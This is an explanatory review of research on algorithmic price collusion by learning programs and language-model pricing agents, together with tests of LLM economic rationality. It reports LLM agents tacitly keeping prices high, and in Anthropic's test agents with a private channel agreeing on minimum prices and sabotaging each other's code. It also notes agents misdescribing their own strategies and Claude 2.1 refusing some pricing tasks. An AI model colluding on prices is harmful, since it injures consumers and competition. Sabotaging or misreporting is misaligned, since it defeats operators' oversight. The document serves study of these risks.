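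When sellers' costs differ, even low swap regret does not always determine the price. In theory, the higher-cost seller then earns nothing, and the other can charge up to about its rival's cost. Maiti and colleagues ran pairs of swap-regret learners for ten million rounds, with prices up to 1 and a cost of zero for the lower-cost seller. When the rival's cost was 0.5, the lower-cost seller most often charged about 0.5. When the rival's cost was 1, so that it could never make a profit, the lower-cost seller most often charged only about 0.8. That price rose if the rival learned faster and fell if the lower-cost seller learned faster. Predicting the price would therefore have required knowing the learning rates as well as both firms' costs and the type of learning rule.

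### A folk theorem for learning programs

Programs that remember recent prices can reward and punish each other, which regret does not take into account. By the folk theorem, if rational players are patient enough, almost any division of profit can be an equilibrium, as long as the game can produce it and each player gets more than the lowest profit the others could force on it.

In the market with three prices, a shop that charges $1 earns at least 50 cents a day whatever its rival does, so each must earn more than that. The shops could earn $1.50 each by always charging $3, or $1.70 and $0.90 if the first charged $2 on two days out of five while the other stayed at $3. They could also end up with barely more than 50 cents each.

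*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) extends this theorem to learning programs. It covers Q-learning and a family of rules that includes gradient learning, in which a program shifts its strategy a little at a time in whichever direction raises its expected payoff. The result assumes that each program sees what the others did, remembers a limited number of past rounds, is patient, and learns in small steps that shrink over time.

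For any division of profit that the folk theorem allows, the researchers find strategies that approximately produce it and make any departure costly, even after an earlier one. They do this by making punishments long enough. They then start the programs close to those strategies. With probability as close to 1 as one likes, gradient learners converge to behaviour equivalent to the chosen strategies, and Q-learners never stop preferring the actions those strategies prescribe.

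The Q-learning theorem thus covers how programs stay at high prices, but it does not explain how programs with arbitrary initial estimates would reach them. A program that starts with the right estimates assigns undercutting a lower value than keeping its price high, and small learning steps prevent a few unusual rounds from reversing that ranking. The same reasoning applies to competitive prices. If both shops always charge $1, neither would earn anything by charging more, so programs that start close to that strategy tend to stay there.

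Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning". Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that learning doesn't rule collusion out. How likely collusion is depends on how many starting points lead to each outcome, a question they leave to future research. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) provides tools for calculating that likelihood in two simple pricing games, for one version of Q-learning that provably converges. For the programs that economists usually simulate, the evidence on likelihood still comes from experiments such as Calvano and colleagues'.

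### Exploiting a predictable learner

A rival who knows how a program learns can exploit it. Suppose a part is worth $10 to a factory, and each day the factory's purchasing program either buys one or doesn't, depending on which choice has the higher total gain so far. The supplier gives the part away for 100 days, so the total for buying reaches $1,000. It then charges slightly less than $20 for the next 100 days. Buying now loses almost $10 a day, but the program keeps buying because the total for buying stays above zero, the total for not buying. By the end, the factory has paid nearly $2,000, almost the full value of the 200 parts.

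The program has no regret of either kind, because it ended up slightly ahead and never buying would have earned it nothing. It would have earned more if it had stopped buying after day 100, but neither kind of regret compares its earnings with those of a plan that changes partway through.

If the supplier knew that the part was worth $10, it could have charged $10 all along. The method is more useful when the value changes from day to day and only the buyer knows it, because a seller must normally leave such a buyer some of the gain. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) shows that a seller can keep nearly all of the gain if the buyer's rule is mean-based. The seller offers several options, each with its own cheap and expensive periods, and times them so that the buyer purchases in every round, however much it values the item. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues,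 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers. The seller only needs to know that each buyer's algorithm is mean-based. Mean-based rules also produce competitive prices when two sellers use them against each other.

### High prices without a threat

A rival can also influence a learner in a way that benefits both of them. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs nothing to make. One uses a no-regret rule, and the other picks a random price between $0 and $100 each day, ignoring the first shop's behavior. The learner does best by charging $50, which wins the sale on half the days and earns $25 a day on average, so it learns to charge about that much. The random shop sells when its own price is lower, and earns $12.50 a day on average. Customers pay an average of $37.50.

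Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that something like this happens with any no-regret learner. If the learner's rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a fixed share of monopoly profit. They also calculated the best fixed rule for the rival. When prices are whole dollars up to $100, the rival charges $99 on roughly 37% of days and otherwise picks a price between about $36 and $98, choosing low prices more often. Against this rule, every price in that range earns the learner about the same, and charging $99 slightly more often makes $98 the learner's best price. The learner settles at $98 and sells on the days when its rival charges $99. Each seller earns about $36 a day, and customers pay about $73 on average.

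Neither program can punish the other, because the rival's rule does not respond to anything and the learner only searches for the price that would have earned it the most. If the learner has low swap regret, neither firm could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. This contradicts the view Calvano and colleagues take from Harrington, that high prices come either from rewards and punishments or from a failure to optimise.

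But the fixed rule is more suspect than it looks. While the learner charges $98, the rival earns $36 a day but could earn $97 by undercutting it. Holding back is profitable only because the learner would respond by cutting its own price. The difference, about $61 a day, is the rival's regret, which an investigator could measure. Two groups of researchers (Chassang and Ortner; Hartline, Long and Zhang) have proposed swap regret as a test for collusive pricing. Such a test would clear the learner and flag the rival, while a search for punishments would find nothing.

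Whether the result counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term for any algorithmic prices above the competitive level, while acknowledging that it also has a narrower meaning. The paper also notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning, the method used in most experiments, is widespread in actual pricing.

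### Programs that bid

Online advertising gives learning programs more practice than almost any other market, because advertisers may bid in thousands of auctions a day. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the textbook advice is to bid what the item is worth to you. Auction theory predicts that, under standard assumptions, both formats raise the same average revenue.

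In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. Bids ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, and a rational bidder would choose 0.95 in either a first-price or a second-price auction. The programs had no memory of past auctions beyond their estimates. After a million auctions, revenue per auction averaged 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format across 1,000 runs.

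The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, and the evidence pointed to what the winner learns. In a first-price auction, a winner saves money by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's, so when the two bids meet again, they tend to meet at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it has no such incentive to bid lower. The larger number of profitable bids in a second-price auction did not explain the gap, which remained when the programs could experiment only with neighbouring bids. When both formats started at low bids, bids rose again in the second-price auction but not in the first-price auction.

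Low bids disappeared when the auctioneer revealed the lowest bid that would have won. The programs could then calculate what every other bid would have earned, as the pricing programs did in the experiments by Asker and colleagues. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to first-price.

Kolumbus and Nisan found almost the opposite ranking with multiplicative weights. In their second-price auction, the item is worth 1 to the first bidder and 0.5 to the second. The first bidder always wins in the long run, but it pays only about 0.27 on average, while theory predicts 0.5. Once the first bidder has learned to bid above 0.5, the second loses with any bid up to 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer a bid of 0.5 to one of 0.1. They also proved that if mean-based learners converge in first-price auctions, the bidder with the higher value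 wins and pays about 0.5.

Differences in setup help reconcile the two studies' results. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both bidders the same value, so a losing bidder in the second-price auction could always gain by bidding more. Their first-price revenue was low only when the programs learned solely from the bids they had made. Multiplicative weights also learns from how other possible bids would have done.

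Kolumbus and Nisan also show that people may gain by misleading their own bidding software. In a second-price auction, an advertiser who values the item at 0.4 and reports this truthfully to the program will always lose to one who reports 0.5. If the advertiser reports 1, the program always wins and pays about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13. In first-price auctions with mean-based learners, the truthful report is best. These results reverse the usual advice that honesty is best only in second-price auctions. But in a first-price auction for two advertising slots, users who misreport in their own interest get 89% of the total value and the auctioneer gets 11%. The auctioneer would get 31% if they reported truthfully.

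It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real auctions. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids, but found that they depended on the settings of the Q-learning programs and vanished when one bidder used another common algorithm. They call algorithmic collusion "an exception and not the rule". They add that advertising agencies often maximise the return on a budget rather than profit. When there are few such bidders, the first-price format brings in less revenue than the second-price format even in equilibrium. A fall in revenue after a change of format is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

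*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) compared several types of bidding program in one set of simulations. The choice between first-price and second-price auctions made almost no difference with Q-learning programs that had fixed values. Second-price auctions earned more from programs that also used information about each auction, while first-price auctions earned more from programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as bidding systems on large advertising platforms do. The number of bidders mattered more than the details of the learning rule, but for programs with budgets, the size of the budget mattered most.

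### What to predict instead

If an economist knows the learning rules, the natural thing to predict is how often each combination of prices or bids will occur in the long run. These frequencies depend on the participants' goals and options, and also on what each program observes, where it starts and how fast it learns. The programs may cycle among several combinations. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the bidders in their first-price auctions experiment forever, the bids kept moving among several low levels. Theory can narrow the possibilities, as it does for two sellers with low swap regret, but often the only way to find the long-run frequencies is to run the programs.

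Firms also choose their learning rules, so economists can apply the idea of equilibrium to that choice by asking whether any firm would gain by switching to another program, given the programs its rivals use. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, using simulated sellers that choose a trained pricing strategy and a rule for updating it during a limited number of rounds. When the sellers had equal costs, each type of program tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices.

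Q-learning programs colluded less when they had fewer rounds together or started with pessimistic estimates. Unequal costs also reduced collusion more than earlier work had suggested. Calvano and colleagues found substantial collusion between sellers with different costs, but they gave both sellers the same learning settings. When Luo and colleagues let each seller pick the settings that worked best for it, most of that collusion disappeared.

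## How do language models behave when they set prices?

Few firms would let a Q-learning program experiment on real customers for the hundreds of thousands of periods it takes to learn to set prices. A language model can set plausible prices from the first day, because its training text covers demand, discounts and price wars, and the firm can describe the goal in ordinary words. The model's parameters stay fixed while it sets prices, so anything it learns about a particular market must be in the text it receives each time, which contains past results and its own earlier notes.

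No short formula describes how a language-model pricing agent learns. Its behaviour may depend on the model, the wording of the goal and the information the firm gives it. Researchers have varied all three in experiments.

### The same goal in different words

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning programs. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its goal, the cost of a unit, a price above which nobody would buy, up to 100 periods of past results and its own latest notes. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. They did not know the demand formula or that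 the rival was a program.

In one example, an agent planned to start with a price slightly above its cost of $1 per unit to see how many customers it would attract. It charged $1.50 while its rival charged $2.76, and it sold 87.58 units for a profit of $43.79. In the second period, it received these figures together with its plan.

The notes improved the agents' decisions. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could read its earlier notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after each period. Of the five models tested, only GPT-4 could do this reliably at the time. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once objecting that pricing advice might take advantage of consumers.

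The researchers compared two sets of instructions. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. In the first, they added that the agent should not take actions "which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales.

With the second prompt, prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, and the collusion index was about 0.55. With the first, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly benchmark, and the sellers' joint profit was close to its maximum. The remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When agents with the first prompt were asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would sell more, they said yes 20 times out of 20. In the experiments by Asker and colleagues,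 similar knowledge had brought Q-learning programs close to competitive prices. Here the agents had the knowledge with either prompt, and prices depended on whether the prompt drew attention to it.

When the two sellers used different prompts, both charged more than the competitive benchmark, but the agent with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the collusion index was about 0.43, so GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 had but well over the competitive profit.

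Wording had a similar effect in first-price auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often. After each auction, the agents learned the lowest bid that would have won. That information had eliminated low bids among Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs, but it did not do so here.

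### Notes about price wars

Researchers can examine the notes that the agents write before choosing a price. The notes from the main experiment contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. By a measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one. Agents with the first prompt, who charged more, wrote 60% of those 221 sentences.

In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, changing an agent's notes had a small effect on its prices. They returned to an early period of each run, replaced the agent's plan with either a warning about price wars or a plan to undercut its rival, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the warning raised the price by 0.039 on average, and the plan to undercut lowered it by 0.038. By comparison, the monopoly benchmark is about 0.93 above cost. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that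 cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The warning had more effect on agents with the second prompt (0.058) than on those with the first (0.020). This suggests that the first prompt had already made agents cautious, even when their notes did not mention price wars.

It is less clear that the agents would have fought a price war. With the first prompt, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less than usual lowered its own price by about 1 cent in the next period. With the second prompt, it lowered its price by about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment. But in this market, a seller who cared only about today's profit would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 4 cents. The agents wrote about avoiding retaliation, but their prices show little sign that they retaliated. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Fish and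 colleagues did not force a price cut to test for punishment.

### Models from four companies

Competing firms may buy their models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets with four sellers and models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. With four sellers, the competitive benchmark falls to 1.33 and the monopoly benchmark rises to 2.05. Lee shortened the first prompt and ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods. Lee used each company's cheapest model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) at its lowest reasoning setting, so the results may not apply to stronger models from the same companies.

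| Model used by all four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available at monopoly prices, and GPT sellers captured none. The GPT result came from overpricing rather than competition. In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly benchmark that they lost too many customers.

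Some Gemini sellers made a similar mistake. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 runs all four agents stayed there. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned at the competitive price, and any of them could have gained by charging less. An agent's description of its strategy is a poor guide to whether the strategy works. The notes of these Gemini agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium, and DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs where those prices were close to the competitive benchmark.

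In most markets, prices started high and fell for about 30 periods. After that, Claude and Gemini agents rarely changed their prices, so the outcome depended largely on where prices stopped falling. Every Claude agent opened at 2.50, and Lee attributes the high prices in some mixed markets to Gemini's higher starting point. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, while two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.33.

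With one seller of each model, the index was 0.02. After Lee allowed for the number of comparisons, this was the only mixed market whose index differed from the average for the models in it by more than chance could easily explain. GPT had a much clearer effect on stability, as prices settled in 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of 120 without them.

Gemini did the most to raise prices but gained the least of the three models that colluded. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini only 0.59. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek, and Gemini was again third.

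Economists have described the same pattern among firms, where a price leader keeps its price high and its rivals charge slightly less and sell more. The leader in Lee's markets rarely retaliated. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, so punishment probably doesn't explain the high prices. The rivals also seem to have missed a chance to earn more, because one seller that charged 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would earn 0.34 instead of 0.20.

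### What the firm shows the model

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, kept the type of model fixed and varied how a firm might use it. Most of their experiments used a market where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first tested seven standard learning rules in this market, pairing each with itself and with all the others. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairs had reached competitive prices. Two of the three exceptions involved UCB, a rule that gives extra weight to actions it has seldom tried. Two UCB programs paired together kept their prices close to the maximum.

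The researchers then compared two main ways of deploying a language model, which we can call the full-history agent and the summary agent.

| | Full-history agent | Summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Results of each recent period, including the rival's prices | A summary of its own results, without the rival's prices |
| What it produces | One price every period | A probability for each available price, from which software draws prices for the next 25 periods |
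| When two compete | High prices | Prices close to the competitive level |
| Consumers' share of the gains from trade | 15% | 95% |

The summary agent is also cheaper to run, because it needs one call to the model every 25 periods.

To see which of these differences mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time in the logit market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the gap between prices and the competitive price. With a full version of the summary agent, updated every 50 periods, prices ended only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Results varied widely between runs, and each version was run only five times, so the ranking of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

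The agents' notes changed in the same way. They discussed the rival's likely behaviour in 96–99% of notes when they had a full history and could see rival prices, but in only 3–6% when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. The summary agent treated pricing as a search for what sells. It kept most of its previous probabilities, gave more weight to recently profitable prices and seldom tried much higher ones. A simple program that followed these principles reproduced the summary agent's final prices more closely than any alternative. When two agents search this way, each one's failed attempts at a high price push it towards lower prices.

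Firms might adopt the summary agent even though it doesn't raise prices. Against four standard learning rules, it earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods. It did this by undercutting the learning rules while they were still experimenting with high prices.

The full-history agent could raise prices by exploiting a simple rival. One such rival raised its price by a step after each sale and lowered it by a step when it sold nothing. From the third period, the agent matched the rival's price. Equal prices split the customers, so the rival sold something every period and kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum price in period 21 and stayed there.

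This did not work against every opponent. A rule called coin betting, which learns from what every possible price would have earned, kept its price a step or two below the agent's high price and earned 71% of the combined profit. After about 200 periods, the agent abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

### One holds the price and the other undercuts

High prices can also emerge between language model agents deployed in different ways. Bichler and colleagues paired the full-history agent with a version of the summary agent that updated every period. At first, both could see the other's prices. After about 45 unsettled periods, both moved close to the maximum price of 0.36. Over the last 100 periods, the full-history agent always charged the maximum. Its rival matched it two thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time. The rival got half the customers when prices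 matched and all of them when it charged less, so it made about two thirds of the sales and earned 66% of the profit.

When the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, it inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The full-history agent usually charged more than the summary agent and lost sales, but it occasionally undercut it to win customers back, then returned to a high price. Customers paid an average price of 0.26 over the last 100 periods, and the summary agent earned 71% of the profit. Hiding rivals' prices had lowered prices when both agents worked from summaries, but it did not make this mixed market competitive. Bichler and colleagues call the pattern "anchor-and-harvest" because one agent's high price serves as an anchor and the other profits by charging less.

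These results come from one run each, and it is hard to predict which agent will undercut the other. In a run with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a point-price agent that worked from summaries took 86% of the profit against one that worked from the full history. In a similar run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and moderate reasoning, the full-history agent took 96%. Prices remained high in both runs.

Lee's Gemini and DeepSeek sellers settled into a milder form of the same arrangement. It is neither competition nor an equal partnership, and one or both agents might be able to do better. Bichler and colleagues do not claim that these patterns are equilibria. That would require showing that neither agent could earn much more by changing its strategy while its rival kept responding as before.

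### How easily does it break down?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices depend on the sellers being alike. They start from the textbook condition for tacit collusion. Let *C* be a seller's profit when both charge the high price, *D* its profit when it undercuts, and *N* its profit at the competitive price. If undercutting leads to competitive prices forever, a seller will keep its price high only if its discount factor is at least

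(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

For the two shops that sell games consoles at $200, *D* is $4,900, *C* is $2,500 and *N* is zero, so each shop must value tomorrow's profit at 49% or more of today's to keep its price at $200. If a shop's rival notices only a share *ρ* of its price cuts, the threshold rises to (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)), which is 66% when the rival notices half of them. High prices last only if both sellers are patient enough, so one impatient or poorly informed seller can end them.

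One experiment placed agents running a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, in a logit market, with ten runs per condition. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, with a higher factor meaning more patience. The average price was 1.80 with two patient agents (discount factor 0.95), 1.62 with one patient and one impatient agent, and 1.47, the competitive benchmark, with two impatient agents (discount factor zero). When both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself hardly changed the price, but pairing it with a trained Q-learning program kept prices within 8% of the competitive level.

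Fish and colleagues had found that discounting made no difference. When they added to their second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. But they didn't specify how strong the preference was. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and can still gain from keeping prices high. Telling an agent that future profit is worth nothing is a much stronger instruction.

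Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as sellers join the market. By their figures, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use the competitive level for two sellers, but that level falls as sellers are added. The decline is much smaller when each price is compared with the competitive level for the same number of sellers.

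| Sellers | Competitive benchmark | Monopoly benchmark | Price reached | Above competitive benchmark | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

The figure for five sellers is an average of the lowest price at the end of each run, so their average price must have been higher. Adding sellers made it harder for prices to settle, but three sellers still reached the monopoly price, and even five kept prices well above the competitive level.

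The choice of model seems to affect prices at least as much as the number of sellers does. Increasing the number of sellers from two to four lowered the price in these experiments from 73% to 42% of the way between the two benchmarks. In Lee's four-seller markets, it was 80% of the way for Claude and 24% for DeepSeek. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough.

Keppo and colleagues got a less reassuring result with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents running on it reached a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly benchmark. Making one of them impatient lowered the average to 2.00, and hiding one seller's data lowered it to 2.09. Both changes reduced prices, as the theory predicts, but neither brought them down to the monopoly level. The changes may even have helped the sellers, since each earns about 0.33 per period if both charge 2.00, compared with 0.24 if both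 charge 2.31. Differences between sellers can therefore increase profits when prices start too high, although they can also push down a profitable price.

The two-seller experiments agree most closely on the effect of information about a rival. Prices fell when Keppo and colleagues kept one seller from seeing its rival, and when Bichler and colleagues did the same to both sellers. Hiding this information may not lower prices in every market, though. In the mixed markets with anchor-and-harvest, one agent could keep prices high for another that saw only its own sales.

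When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, the price the agents charged fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost and far below the competitive benchmark. However, Lee cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion between language models that chose quantities rather than prices, while outside enforcement did. Firms also have little reason to include an instruction that costs them most of their profit. A well-meaning seller who asks the model about the risk may learn nothing useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said that it would not.

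### Agents with a private channel

None of these agents could send each other messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which some could. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, as an ordinary cartel would, in written messages that an investigator could read.

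When Anthropic also removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which the company describes as collusion too. This is weaker evidence, because sellers who compete fiercely also end up with identical prices. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the prices were above cost, and the company did not publish the prices. It also did not say which models played or how many times, so the result cannot be compared directly with those of the other experiments.

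Press coverage made the episode sound more dramatic. In *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, an article for the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, Knudsen (2026) reported in the headline that the test had led to price-fixing and sabotage. The sabotage came from a separate experiment, in which three agents were told to rewrite the same software in three different languages and began to disable each other's work.

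Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to agents behaving similarly when they share a model and a situation. But similarity does not always help them cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy. They then betrayed each other at the same moment, and their total reward collapsed.

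## Do language models choose like rational consumers?

Reminding GPT-4 pricing agents of something they already knew changed the prices they set. A rational agent wouldn't rank its options differently just because the wording changed. But an agent's price also depends on its guess about what its rival will do, so the pricing experiments can't show whether the agents' preferences were unstable or only their guesses. Shopping is a better test of preferences because a consumer with a fixed budget doesn't have to guess what a rival will do.

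### Two purchases that contradict each other

Economists infer what a buyer likes from what it buys, a method they call revealed preference. If the buyer takes one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it must like the first at least as much.

Suppose a buyer has $10 to spend on bread and cheese each day. On Monday, a loaf costs $1 and a cheese $2, and the buyer takes 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. Each bundle costs $10 on the day the buyer chose it but would have cost $8 on the other day. So on each day, the buyer could have bought the other day's bundle and had $2 left for more food. If the buyer always wants more food, no utility function makes both choices the best available.

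The choices would not contradict each other if the buyer had taken 4 loaves and 3 cheeses on Monday, and 3 loaves and 4 cheeses on Tuesday. Each of those bundles would have cost $11 on the other day, more than the buyer could afford.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency score to measure how serious such contradictions are. The score is the largest share of the buyer's budget that an economist can count as available without finding a contradiction. In the first example, counting only $9 of the $10 budget leaves the contradiction in place, because the rejected bundle costs $8. The contradiction disappears at $8, so the score is 0.8. A trader who bought each bundle on the day it costs $8 and sold it to this buyer for $10 on the other day would keep a fifth of what the buyer spends.

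With two goods, comparing purchases in pairs is enough. With more goods, a contradiction can involve three or more purchases, as when the buyer chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The general test covers these cases too. Write *p*·*x* for the cost of bundle *x* at prices *p*, and suppose the buyer chose *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ. The choice reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over another chosen bundle *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain of these preferences leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ, then *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ. In words, the preferred bundle *x*ₜ must not have been cheaper than *x*ₛ when the buyer chose *x*ₛ.

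Paul Samuelson introduced the pairwise version in 1938 and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. In 1967, Afriat proved that a set of purchases passes the general test if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. "Well-behaved" means the function has no jumps, rises with the quantity of each good and does not favour extremes over mixtures. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because of the "if and only if", no further test of the same purchases can show that a buyer that has passed isn't maximising something.

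### GPT-3.5 on a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly chosen prices. The goods were two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. The researchers scored each set of 25 decisions and collected 100 sets for each pair of goods. They also recruited 347 Americans for a parallel experiment.

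In the standard version, the researchers stated prices as the number of units one point would buy. In one variation, they stated the same prices as the number of points needed to buy one unit. In the other, they replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 bundles to choose from.

| Goods | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 bundles |
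|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, and 81 to 95 of every 100 sets of its choices contained no contradictions. This was unlikely to happen by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random contradicted themselves. But the model's consistency fell sharply when the researchers reworded the prices, even though it could still afford the same bundles. When it divided money with a stranger, it even tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive. People also became less consistent in both variations, but the drop was smaller.

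Chen and colleagues suspect that the model defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That can only be part of the explanation, because a buyer who always splits the points evenly, or always takes equal amounts of the two goods, passes the test.

### Menus for newer models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used menus instead of budgets. They asked twelve models, from the older GPT-4o to Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

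When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. If a model ranked A above B and B above C, it also ranked A above C at least 95% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so 86% of the time.

These results average over the order of the options, which strongly affected the models' choices. When the researchers offered the same investment twice, as A and as B, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one of the letters. This bias can decide the choice between two investments that are almost equally good. In every model, adding a third investment that was worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two to some degree.

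*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) applies a looser standard to two more recent models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which chose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. Under this standard, a model's ranking of the watches can vary randomly from one choice to the next, but the probability of each ranking can't depend on which watches are on the menu. Adding a watch to the menu can therefore never make a model that meets the standard more likely to choose one of the watches already there. Both models departed from the standard, but DeepSeek did so less than GPT-6 Luna.

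Language models seem to choose more rationally when they reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models on the axioms behind expected utility, such as the rule against circular rankings. According to Andrews, violations were widespread, but models that used more reasoning followed the axioms much more closely.

### A utility for a pet parrot

Experiments with budgets and menus cover a narrow range of goods. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of possible states of the world, drawn from a list of 500, and had them choose one from each pair by answering A or B. The states included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each state.

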